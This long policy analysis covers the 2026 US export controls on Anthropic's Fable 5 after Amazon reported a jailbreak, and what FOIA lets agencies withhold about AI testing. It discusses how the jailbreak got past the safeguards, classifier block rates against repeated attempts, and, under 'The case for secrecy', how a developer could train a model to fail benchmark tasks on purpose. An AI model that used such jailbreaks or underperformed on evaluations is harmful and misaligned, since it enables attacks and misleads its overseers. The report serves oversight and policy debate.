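Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone.

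### Whether the flaw was serious

The officials' argument was stronger than their critics usually acknowledged. One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they had not reached the level of Mythos. On this view, it hardly matters that the flaws in Amazon's report were simple. The jailbreak showed that Fable 5's safeguards could fail, and that failure was more worrying than the same failure in a rival model because the model behind Fable 5 was much better at hacking.

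Epoch AI's finding that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploitation supports the premise. But the argument holds only if Amazon's method, or something close to it, gave access to Fable 5's most dangerous skills. FOX Business reported that the method unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, while Axios' sources spoke only of "portions" of them.

Anthropic said Amazon's jailbreak unblocked very little and considered it minor. The company divides jailbreaks into minor ones, which unblock only tasks that are probably harmless; narrow harmful ones, which unblock a specific dangerous task; and universal ones. It had set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless requests so that a small failure would not expose anything dangerous.

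Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. These results are good evidence that Amazon's examples did not require a Mythos-class model, though they come from the company with the most to lose. They do not show what would have happened if someone had used the jailbreak on a harder target.

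After reading the paper, Moussouris agreed with Anthropic. Moussouris considered the behaviour ordinary defensive work and thought no developer could remove it without making the model worse at repairing software. Moussouris has relevant experience from sitting on the Cyber Safety Review Board and helping to renegotiate an international agreement on exports of hacking tools. The main reason for caution about this assessment is that Anthropic chose which outside expert would see the paper.

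The open letter of 14 June drew more than 100 signatures. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led the group, which addressed the letter to Lutnick and Cairncross. The signers argued that Mythos-class models were not unique and that what Amazon had found was not an offensive capability. They asked Commerce to lift the controls.

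Moussouris acknowledged that the other signers had not read Amazon's paper. They knew from their own work what rival models could do, so the letter is useful evidence of that, but much weaker evidence of how far this jailbreak went. Many of them also use such models every day and had just lost access to one.

A fairly simple test could have settled the dispute. Testers could have used the jailbreak on tasks where Mythos-class models are far ahead, such as the last stages of ExploitBench, and compared Fable 5's scores with those of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5. If Fable 5 had scored close to Mythos 5, officials would have been right to worry, even if every flaw in Amazon's paper was trivial. If the filters had stopped Fable 5, or it had scored no higher than GPT-5.5, the case for an emergency shutdown would have been weak. Anthropic's account is more convincing on the public evidence, but only because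 the government has published no evidence of its own.

### Whether Anthropic responded adequately

Officials were as angry about Anthropic's attitude as about the flaw. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government then reluctantly imposed the controls. The start of his post, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, presents this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, and he did not claim to have been on the calls.

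A senior official told FOX Business that Anthropic had been reckless and that the company had said Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side says it got a call at 1 pm giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. The company says the government had given it only verbal evidence by that evening, and the letter did not describe the concern.

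Some of this may be a misunderstanding. Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. The company meant this as a technical argument, but an official who wanted the model withdrawn could have heard it as a refusal. Anthropic may also have learned of the jailbreak from Amazon before the government called, in which case it had more information than the officials' 90-minute warning provided. But a developer can't fix a flaw in 90 minutes if it doesn't know which one the government means.

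Senator Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised questions about whether the decision was really about security. The suspicion is reasonable, because the administration and Anthropic had been in court for months over the supply-chain designation. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) notes, however, that OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June at the administration's request. This counts against the suspicion because it shows that the government was not concerned only about Anthropic, although it ordered Anthropic to hold back and only asked OpenAI to.

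### CAISI's retest and the end of the controls

Officials at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite. Many specialists think no developer can build such safeguards. The government eventually accepted less. Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the method Amazon had used. A classifier here is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of hacking. By the company's measurement, the new classifier blocks the method in more than 99% of cases.

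CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to the Miami Herald, it approved the new ones before the controls were lifted. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree that both sets are "extraordinarily strong". The public has this assessment from Anthropic, the company whose safeguards were tested, without a score, the number of attempts or a list of the tasks.

The verdict on the old safeguards is awkward for the government. If CAISI already held this view on 12 June, Commerce shut down the model against the judgement of its own testers, or without asking them. If CAISI reached it later, the evaluation that Kessler cited may have been hasty or may have covered a different question. Alternatively, the safeguards may have been very strong overall, with one serious gap that the new classifier closed. CAISI's report would show which explanation is right.

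An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts against a 99% block rate has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, which would make the remaining risk small. CAISI could confirm this from its own test records.

The fix hinders defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, much as Moussouris had predicted, but gives no figure for the increase.

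In addition to the new classifier, Anthropic promised the government before 30 June that it would provide earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, computing power and faster warnings about jailbreaks. Outsiders can't tell whether Commerce lifted the controls because the risk had fallen or because the government had been promised better access. Lutnick announced on 1 July that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although developers officially don't need approval.

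The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls on Fable 5, although Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. This order makes sense if officials were judging the users. When Fable 5 returned for everyone, Mythos 5 was still available only to US organisations that the government had approved. Anthropic describes this arrangement as coordination. It isn't clear what legal power, if any, the government would have used if Anthropic had added a customer without approval.

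### Who assessed what

The table sets out the public record. Several entries depend on one anonymous source or on a party to the dispute.

| Body | Reported action | Source | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on the same code | Luta Security; Anthropic | Paper and scores not public |
| CAISI | Probably tested Fable 5 before release; tested old and new safeguards | Anthropic; Anthropic | Results; whether it checked Amazon's finding before the letter |
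| BIS | Relied on an evaluation that Kessler attributed to CAISI | S&P Global | Date, author and content of the evaluation |
| NSA | Pressed for controls before the release; checked Amazon's finding | Herrera and Nolan; eWeek | Whether the check took place, and whether analysts ran the model |
| Treasury | Bessent received the warning and joined the meeting on 12 June | Herrera and Nolan; Cai and Haslett | Whether any Treasury staff examined the evidence |
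| ONCD | Cairncross joined the meeting and spoke to Amodei | Cai and Haslett | What Cairncross advised |
| OSTP | Worked with Anthropic on the approach behind the executive order | Anthropic | Any part in the suspension or its end |

OSTP is the most notable absence. The executive order gives its director, Michael Kratsios, an advisory role, but the published accounts of the meetings and calls do not name him. Anthropic mentions OSTP only as one of several offices it had worked with over ten weeks. Kratsios may have been among the "other senior officials" at the Friday meeting, but nothing public shows that OSTP assessed the model.

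### What a published assessment would have settled

Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak on four criteria, which any agency could have assessed in June: how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

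On the first question, Anthropic's comparison with other models points to a small gain, which a government test of the same models would have confirmed or refuted. The real disagreement was over the second question, which has no public answer. On the third, Moussouris reports that the researchers had to do some of the work by hand, which suggests that the jailbreak was not a ready-made attack tool. The answer to the fourth depends on whether the five other companies had found the jailbreak independently. Two pages of results could have covered all four questions without revealing the method.

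A dated assessment would also have shown who did the evaluation and whether it came before the letter. The four House members asked for much of this on 18 June, including the technical evaluations, the names of the bodies that took part and the results for rival models. They wanted a reply by 26 June and offered to hear the sensitive parts in a classified session.

Publishing the test results would have left some questions open. Establishing whether Amodei refused to fix the flaw, or whether 90 minutes was a fair deadline, would take call records or testimony under oath. A court or Congress would have to decide whether export law covers a model that customers use over the internet. Even with complete scores, officials would have had to weigh a small chance of a serious attack against the certain loss of a tool that defenders were already using.

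## What the law lets agencies keep from outsiders

The test results and messages that could settle the arguments about Fable 5 are government records. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency has to release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. But a message between the NSA and OSTP about a model is very hard to get, because two or three exemptions may cover it and each agency will want to be consulted before the other releases it. If the message went to the president's immediate staff, FOIA may not apply at all.

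### How a request works

FOIA gives an agency 20 working days to decide whether to comply with a request. The agency can take 10 more in unusual circumstances, for example if it has to consult another agency with a substantial interest in the record. If it misses the deadline, the requester can sue without first appealing inside the agency. In court, the agency has to prove that an exemption applies, and the judge may read the record in private to check.

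The exemptions allow agencies to withhold information but don't themselves forbid its release. An agency may use one only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if a law prohibits release. It must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. For example, CAISI could not withhold an entire 30-page report just because two pages contain an exploit.

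Four exemptions matter most for assessments of AI models.

| Exemption | Test | Must the agency withhold? |
|---|---|---|
| 1: classified information | An executive order allows secrecy for defence or foreign policy, and officials have in fact classified the record properly | Yes, until an authorised official declassifies it |
| 3: secrecy under another statute | The other statute leaves no discretion, sets criteria for withholding or names the types of information to withhold | Depends on that statute |
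| 4: business information | A trade secret, or commercial or financial information that came from outside the government and is privileged or confidential | Usually, because the Trade Secrets Act makes unauthorised disclosure a crime |
| 5: internal deliberation and other privileges | A memo or letter within or between agencies that an opponent in a lawsuit could not normally get | No; the government can choose to release it |

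Officials may classify a broad range of information under Executive Order 13526, the general order on classification. The categories include intelligence methods, cryptology, technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, according to an exemption sheet in records published by the transparency group U.S. Right to Know (2023). An NSA memo comparing a model's exploits with those of a foreign service would fit several of these categories. To get the classified benchmark, a requester would have to persuade a judge that officials had classified it improperly.

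Exemption 5 covers more of the routine communication between agencies. Agencies use it most often to invoke the deliberative process privilege, which protects advice and drafts written before a decision so that officials can be frank. The privilege usually doesn't cover plain facts or the decision itself. For example, an NSA analyst's note telling OSTP that the threshold for covered models is too low would count as deliberation. The NSA director's signed determination is a decision, so the privilege shouldn't cover it, although Exemptions 1 and 3 probably would.

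Exemption 5 also covers a separate privilege for presidential communications, which protects advice to the president and close White House advisers. Courts have applied it to whole documents, including facts and material written after a decision. An agency therefore has a stronger case for withholding test scores if it can show that the test report was part of such advice than if it relies on the deliberative process privilege alone.

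### The NSA and its dealings with Google

Section 6 of the National Security Agency Act of 1959 provides that no law "shall be construed to require the disclosure of" the NSA's organisation, functions or activities. Because this is a separate statute, it qualifies under Exemption 3, and it covers unclassified information too. The leading case on its scope concerns the NSA's contacts with a technology company, so most of the reasoning would apply to its contacts with Anthropic or OpenAI.

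In January 2010 Google disclosed an attack that had mainly targeted the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. On 4 February, two newspapers reported that Google had contacted the NSA right after the attack. The same day, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, filed a FOIA request for any agreement between Google and the NSA on cyber security, and for their communications about the encryption of Gmail. The NSA gave what is known as a Glomar response, saying it could neither confirm nor deny that it had such records.

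EPIC sued and lost, and the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the refusal. Judge Brown (2012) wrote in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency* that the NSA protects government computers, many of which run commercial software. Confirming or denying that it had discussed Gmail's security with Google might therefore reveal whether the agency considered the attack a threat to those computers. Either answer would disclose an NSA activity, which Section 6 allows the agency to keep secret.

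The court then extended this protection to any relationship between the NSA and a private company, which it counted as an activity even if the company made the first contact. The NSA didn't have to show that disclosure would do harm, because Congress had already decided when it passed Section 6 that disclosure could be harmful. The agency also didn't have to search for the records before refusing the request.

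EPIC argued that the relationship was already public knowledge. The NSA's former director had called cooperation with companies such as Google "inevitable". According to the district court's opinion in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency*, the agency itself acknowledged working "with a broad range of commercial partners and research associates". But Brown held that press reports and a former official's comments cannot waive the NSA's protection. Only an official acknowledgement by the agency can, and it has to match the specific information requested.

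On this reasoning, neither Senator Warner's remark about Mythos nor the anonymous officials' corrections would force the NSA to confirm the exercise. Executive Order 14409 would help a requester more, because it officially gives the NSA's director a role in deciding which models are covered. But Brown cites an earlier ruling that a president's disclosure of one NSA programme did not require the government to reveal how the programme worked. The NSA could therefore acknowledge its role and still refuse to confirm that it had tested a particular model. It would have more trouble refusing to say whether it had any contact with CAISI, because the two published joint guidance in October.

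The court also suggested that companies might hesitate to approach the NSA if a FOIA request could reveal it. That argument is less convincing for AI developers, who often announce government testing themselves. But the ruling doesn't depend on it, because Section 6 is worded so broadly.

The NSA still has to give the court a reasonably specific sworn explanation. In an earlier case, brought by the Church of Scientology, the D.C. Circuit rejected an NSA statement because it only asserted that disclosure would reveal the agency's functions. The court accepted the NSA's statement in the Google case because the agency named the function and explained how even a yes or no answer would reveal something about it.

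Section 6 doesn't prohibit disclosure, however. The NSA's *FOIA Handbook* says that officials may release information when doing so causes no harm, even if an exemption is available. Section 6 would not stop the NSA's director from publishing the number of covered models, though classification might. Two other laws in the handbook are stricter. One requires intelligence sources and methods to be protected, and the other bans releasing classified information about communications intelligence and security to unauthorised people.

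The handbook lists another law that might apply after June's export controls. It lets the agency withhold technical data with a military use if exporting the data would require a licence. The NSA could perhaps use it to withhold a detailed report on an export-controlled model, but only if the report itself contained such data; a licence requirement for the model wouldn't be enough.

### CAISI and the developers' information

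CAISI has no equivalent of Section 6. Requests for its records go through NIST. Because CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, Exemption 1 shouldn't cover most of its own work. The main obstacle to disclosure is Exemption 4, because CAISI's reports are partly about companies' unreleased products.

The Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* lists three requirements for withholding information other than trade secrets under Exemption 4: it must be commercial or financial, come "from a person", which includes a company, and be privileged or confidential. Agencies once generally had to show that releasing information a company was required to submit would harm the company's competitive position. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*, as FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4* explains. A developer now has a good case that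 information it normally keeps private is confidential.

The exemption for confidential business information covers a developer's description of how a model's safeguards work, or the date of a planned release. It fits a test score much less well. If CAISI's staff ran 50 tasks and the model solved 20, they produced that result themselves and didn't get it from the developer. CAISI could reply that the score reveals a confidential property of an unreleased product, but that argument becomes weak once the model is public and anyone can run similar tests.

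Suppose a model writes a working exploit for an unpatched flaw in hospital software during a CAISI test, and the exploit isn't classified. Nobody should want CAISI to publish it, but none of FOIA's nine exemptions covers information just because it is dangerous. The exemption for law enforcement records covers those whose release could endanger someone's life, but a routine model test isn't a law enforcement investigation. CAISI would need to have the exploit classified or find another statute that protects it. This gives testers a legitimate reason to ask for classification, though the rest of the report could stay unclassified.

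CAISI might have much stronger protection if its agreements with developers are cooperative research and development agreements, or CRADAs. Congress created these contracts so that federal laboratories could work with companies. According to a summary of a patent-related lawsuit from the legal research service Midpage (2013), the government must not disclose confidential information that the company supplied, and it may choose to protect information that the agency produced itself for up to five years.

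A court applied the five-year rule to NOAA, another Commerce agency. NOAA had chosen a private partner to develop electronic nautical charts, and DeLorme, a mapmaker that had also been interested in the project, wanted the chart data. According to vLex's *DeLorme Pub. Co. v. NOAA*, the judge let NOAA withhold the charts under Exemption 3 for five years from their development. If a CAISI agreement is a CRADA, CAISI could try to withhold its own scores in the same way. At the pace AISI estimated, cyber capabilities would double almost 13 times in five years, so the scores would be mostly of historical interest by the time CAISI had to release them.

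It isn't clear whether any of the agreements is a CRADA. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that a spokesperson in May described the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships as reflecting "updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding). Agencies use that name for many kinds of agreement, so it makes sense for a requester to ask for the agreement before the test results and check whether it cites section 3710a of title 15, the law on CRADAs.

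### OSTP, ONCD and the president's staff

FOIA's definition of an agency includes the Executive Office of the President, but not every office within it is subject to the law. In a 1980 case about Henry Kissinger's telephone notes, the Supreme Court excluded the president's immediate staff and units whose sole function is to advise and assist the president. An official 2008 list of offices subject to FOIA, on OSTP's web page *Mission of the Office of Science and Technology Policy*, includes OSTP but excludes the National Security Council and the White House Office, where the chief of staff works.

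ONCD did not exist in 2008, but it treats itself as subject to FOIA. It proposed its first FOIA rules in the Federal Register (2026) on 31 March. The rules would cover records that ONCD created or obtained and that it controls when it receives the request. An NSA memo in ONCD's files could therefore be an ONCD record, though the NSA's exemptions would protect its contents. ONCD (*FOIA and Legal*) and OSTP (*Science*) both tell requesters that they do not process requests for the White House Office.

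OSTP says it most often withholds personal details and "deliberative, pre-decisional advice" (OSTP (2023)). Its director, Kratsios, also holds a White House post, and the executive order has the agencies consult him in that post. The White House could therefore argue that an NSA message to him about the benchmark is a presidential record, even if he would also have read it had the NSA sent it to OSTP.

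The Kissinger case supports that argument. The Court held that notes Kissinger had made as a presidential assistant did not become State Department records when he moved them there. But if OSTP staff received the NSA's message, worked on it and filed it, a requester has a good argument that it belongs to OSTP. Requesters would be wise to ask for the messages of OSTP's staff as well as its director's.

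The same distinction applies to the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to the president and chief of staff. Its own files are probably presidential records, but a copy held by the Director of National Intelligence's office or the Federal Trade Commission would still be an agency record. The distinction also makes the planned move of CAISI officials more important, because requesters can still ask for what the officials write if they work for OSTP or ONCD, but probably won't be able to get their new records if they join the White House Office.

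Presidential records come under a different law, the Presidential Records Act of 1978. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026) explains that the United States owns these records but the president controls them while in office. The public cannot get them until five years after the presidency ends, and the president can restrict some categories for up to 12 years. Trump's current term ends in January 2029, so those periods end in January 2034 and January 2041. Even then, a former or sitting president can claim privilege.

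The Justice Department disputes even this limited right of access. On 1 April 2026, its Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional and that Trump does not have to follow it. On 20 May, Judge John Bates ruled that the White House had to keep complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026).

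The administration appealed, and on 16 October it argued that the papers belong to Trump, not the public (Johnson 2026, *Do Americans own the president's papers?*). Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reports that the appeal judges pressed the administration's lawyer hard on what would limit a president's power over official papers if he owned them. The court had apparently not ruled by early December. If the administration wins, the White House's records of an AI assessment might not survive until 2034.

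### One request to three agencies

Suppose CAISI tests an unreleased model, writes an unclassified 30-page report and emails it to the NSA and OSTP. An NSA analyst replies with comments about foreign hackers, and an OSTP employee writes a summary with a recommendation for Kratsios. On Monday 7 December 2026, a reporter asks NIST, the NSA and OSTP for these records. The table gives the likely answers, judging from the statutes and the Google case.

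| Record | NIST, for CAISI | NSA | OSTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date, methods and public benchmarks in the report | Release | Refuse to confirm or deny that it has the report | Consult NIST, then release |
| CAISI's scores | Could go either way; the case for release is stronger once the model is public | Same refusal | Probably follow NIST |
| Developer's technical details | Withhold under Exemption 4 | Same refusal | Withhold under Exemption 4 |
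| NSA analyst's comments | Consult the NSA, then withhold under Exemption 3, and 1 if classified | Same refusal | Consult the NSA, then withhold |
| OSTP's summary for Kratsios | No copy | No copy | Withhold under Exemption 5, or treat as a presidential record |

OSTP's copy of the NSA's comments is no easier to get than the NSA's own, because Section 6 protects information about the NSA's activities no matter which agency holds it. OSTP could also refuse to confirm that it has the comments, though that would be unusual. It gave only one such response in fiscal 2025, partly under Exemption 3.

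The agencies should decide by 6 January, or by 21 January if they need to consult one another. The NSA may be the only one to answer near the deadline, because it can refuse without a search. EPIC received its refusal in less than five weeks, but the lawsuit ended 27 months after the request.

OSTP would probably be much slower. Its *2026 Chief Freedom of Information Act Officer Annual Report* (2026) shows that the agency has two full-time FOIA staff and one lawyer who spends a lot of time helping them. The office received 239 requests in fiscal 2025 and ended the year with a backlog of about 287. It answered simple requests in an average of seven days, but only 9% of the requests it processed were simple. A request involving three agencies would almost certainly count as complex.

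Delays are common across the government. *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from OGIS, the federal office that mediates FOIA disputes, found that 25 large agencies lost 16% of their full-time FOIA staff in a year while their backlogs grew by 27%. *40 Months?* (2025), an analysis by the advocacy group Open the Books, found that complex requests took an average of 267 days in 2024. If those are working days, which agencies' own statistics usually count, the average was more than a year.

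The NSA gives no average of its own. It reports its figures through the Defense Department, which had 21,436 overdue requests at the end of fiscal 2024 (Blutstein (2025), in *FOIA News*). If NIST refers part of the request to the NSA, the reporter may keep the original place in the queue, because under a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the NSA orders referred requests by the date the first agency received them.

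The reporter can ask for faster treatment by showing an urgent need to inform the public about government activity. Agencies have ten days to decide whether to grant it, and OSTP took about eight on average in 2025. A narrower request would probably help more. The reporter could ask NIST for only the report, by title and date, and request the emails separately. NIST could then release the parts that don't involve the NSA or the White House without waiting for either.

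### What Congress can get

FOIA "is not authority to withhold information from Congress", so NIST cannot refuse a committee's request merely because Exemption 4 or 5 would cover the record. But the provision doesn't entitle Congress to any particular document. A committee has to negotiate for it, use its influence over the agency's budget, or issue a subpoena. OSTP reports that one subpoena in fiscal 2025 involved so many records that processing them added to its FOIA backlog.

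This power belongs mainly to committees, and so to the majority party. The four House members who wrote to Commerce about Fable 5 could ask for the technical evaluations but could not compel the department to hand them over. The Justice Department has long held that a member acting alone has the same rights under FOIA as anyone else. A member may have even fewer rights at the NSA, because intelligence agencies cannot release records under FOIA to any government body other than a US state, territory or local government. Congress probably meant to exclude foreign governments, but the literal wording also excludes a congressional office.

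The House and Senate intelligence committees have the best access to classified findings. The National Security Act requires the president to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. They would expect to hear about work like the NSA's tests of Mythos on classified systems. A routine test of a commercial model under Executive Order 14409 is less clearly an intelligence activity, because its purpose is to protect US hospitals and banks. A committee could remove the doubt by asking specifically for the determinations.

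Members of Congress and cleared staff who read a classified finding generally cannot publish it. They can question the testers in a closed session, ask for an unclassified summary or press the agency to declassify the result. Until the agency declassifies it, outsiders must rely on a member's account, as they did with Senator Warner's.

Congress has much less access to White House records. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Presidential Records Act gives it no right to a sitting president's records. After the president leaves office, a committee can subpoena them from the National Archives if it needs them for its work and cannot get the information elsewhere. The former president can then claim privilege and go to court, as Trump did in 2021 over records from his first term. A committee that wants a CAISI report would therefore do better to demand it from NIST, which has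 the original, than from a White House adviser who received a copy.

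## What was withheld in 2026, and the case for and against

Between May and October 2026 the Trump administration took down a page about its testing agreements, reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations, and refused to release the voluntary framework. It has formally explained only the refusal, and only after a nonprofit sued.

### The removed page

On Tuesday 5 May CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and on Friday it took the announcement down. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the link showed an error message the following Monday and later redirected to CAISI's main site. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately responded to Reuters. The only explanation so far comes from the Washington Post, which, according to Uren, reported "sensitivity" at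 the White House.

The removal kept almost nothing secret, because Axios and other outlets had already reported the agreements. It probably doesn't weaken a FOIA request either, since an agency cannot undo an official acknowledgement by deleting it. If the Post is right, the main effect was to show CAISI's staff and the three developers that the White House could reverse a Commerce announcement within days.

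### The pause on CAISI's reports

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new executive order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. The pause came as concern grew that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", a statement that neither confirmed nor explained the pause.

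The Journal published its story on the day Anthropic released Fable 5, three days before Commerce restricted the model. The pause may be one reason CAISI has not published the tests that could have settled that dispute. But CAISI had rarely published results for American models before, except to compare them with Chinese ones, so it might not have published these tests even without the pause.

The pause had at least one exception. On 23 July CAISI and Britain's AISI published their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, alongside scores for American models. Officials may have exempted foreign models, or made an exception because anyone would soon be able to download this one. Either way, they evidently didn't think publishing a hacking-test score was dangerous in itself.

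CAISI does not appear to have published another evaluation of hacking ability since. The order's deadlines for the benchmark and framework passed on 1 August, so the reported reason for the pause is weaker than it was in June. Publishing evaluations only of Chinese models would also make CAISI's reports less credible, because readers who see only comparisons in which American models do better can't tell whether CAISI would publish the opposite result.

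### The unpublished framework

Section 3(a) of the executive order's published text requires a "classified benchmarking process". Section 3(b) calls for the voluntary framework but doesn't classify it. The nondisclosure terms that Section 3(b) requires protect the models developers hand over, not the framework's text. However, the order doesn't require the White House to publish the framework.

When the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, an official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" things "to everyone" merely because they were unclassified. The next day, officials went through the document with invited companies. Sources told Axios that only participating companies would see the details. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it on 10 September.

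By then the White House was facing a lawsuit from Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power. The group had filed FOIA requests with ONCD, OSTP, Treasury and BIS on 7 August. It sued on 1 September and asked the court for a preliminary injunction, which would have forced a quick release. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says the group wants to know what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority it rests on. The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records.

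ONCD replied for all four agencies on 30 October and refused to release anything, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, describes the letter and the attached index, which Protect Democracy had posted online. The index lists 30 records totaling 60 pages.

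| Record | Length | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, including discussion of legal authority | 7 pages | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages telling developers which trusted partners could have early access | 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

Protect Democracy had also asked for the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, apparently the clearinghouse for software flaws that the order put under Treasury. The index lists no record of those terms. Among the documents it reviewed, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims as of 6 November.

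ONCD wrote in its letter that disclosing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security", which is the strongest official reason so far for keeping it secret. This is hard to reconcile with the official's August remark, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Exemption 1 applies only to records that officials have actually classified. They may have classified the framework after August, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely. If it was already classified on 4 August, all the company staff who reviewed it should have held security clearances. The date of classification is therefore one of the first things to ask about.

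The government also relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act is an odd basis for withholding a framework that officials wrote themselves, because it protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government.

Outsiders can still learn a good deal from the index. It describes the 28 messages as clearing partners for early access to "a covered model", which is the closest thing to an official statement that the government treats some model as covered. It doesn't name the model or mention a determination by the NSA's director. The earliest message is from 25 June, one day before OpenAI began its restricted release of GPT-5.6 and the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Officials were therefore approving partners more than a month before the framework was complete.

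The index also traces the partners' names to confidential customer lists that companies submitted to ONCD. This suggests that ONCD plays a large part in choosing who gets a model early, although the order assigns that job to "the Federal Government" without naming an office. ONCD is probably the place to start for a developer or reporter who wants to know how the choice is made.

### The case for secrecy

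Officials have explained themselves only in fragments, but there is a stronger case for secrecy than they have made in public. Attackers and developers can both study a hacking test and adapt to it. Semafor observes that governments don't use secret methods to approve medicines or test the safety of cars. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a disease can't adapt to the plan of a drug trial.

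Attackers could use some of the material directly. A realistic test may include unpatched flaws, and a capable model will write working exploits for them. The testers' tools and hints can be valuable too. Automatic hints alone clearly improved GPT-5.5's results on ExploitBench, so a criminal who copied the government's best set-up might get much more out of an ordinary model. Detailed results would also show which model is most worth stealing or jailbreaking, and for which kind of attack.

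Developers who knew the tasks could train a model to do badly on them. On the imaginary benchmark of 50 tasks, where 25 passes make a model covered, a model that passes 55% of such tasks in the long run has a 20% chance of falling short by bad luck. If its developer trained it to fail about five tasks that it would otherwise pass, that chance would rise to 72%. An honest developer could also spoil the benchmark for later models by accidentally training them on published tasks.

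The NSA has secrets of its own to protect. If it announced that a model's exploits were better than a foreign intelligence service's, it would reveal what it knows about that service. If it listed the classified systems in which Mythos found flaws, spies would know which ones to target.

Facts that are harmless alone can also reveal secrets when combined. Suppose CAISI publishes scores for ten models and the NSA names the four that are covered. If the two agencies' tests rank the models in the same order, readers can place the secret threshold between the fourth- and fifth-highest scores. This may be the best reason for pausing CAISI's reports while other agencies were choosing a threshold, though no official has publicly given this reason.

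Finally, the government depends on what companies choose to share. Developers hand over unreleased models, details of their safeguards and lists of customers, and they might share less if they expected it to reach the press. Protect Democracy (2026) noted in its complaint that two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing public offerings in 2026 that were expected to be among the largest in history. A bad test result could lower the price of such an offering, which gives investors as much reason to want the result as it gives the company to keep it secret.

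### The case for publication

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, is one of the more sympathetic critics of the pause. In a letter of 26 June, he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, OSTP's director, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd praised the NSA's expertise and accepted that foreign governments might steal American technology or sabotage models. But he argued that published findings help other researchers, including the private groups that test models for the leading developers. He also credited CAISI's reports on DeepSeek with helping American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

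CAISI published the Kimi K3 assessment less than four weeks later, though there is no evidence that the letter influenced it. The assessment is a good example of what Budd wanted. The two governments gave Kimi K3 and American models the same tests, so a researcher could compare them directly. Without such reports, researchers have to compare models using results from developers, who may count attempts differently or use different tools.

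Allies also lose a common measure, though some are affected more than others. Britain has its own testing institute and works with CAISI, so it probably learns much of what it needs through private channels. Countries without such an institute have to rely on what others publish.

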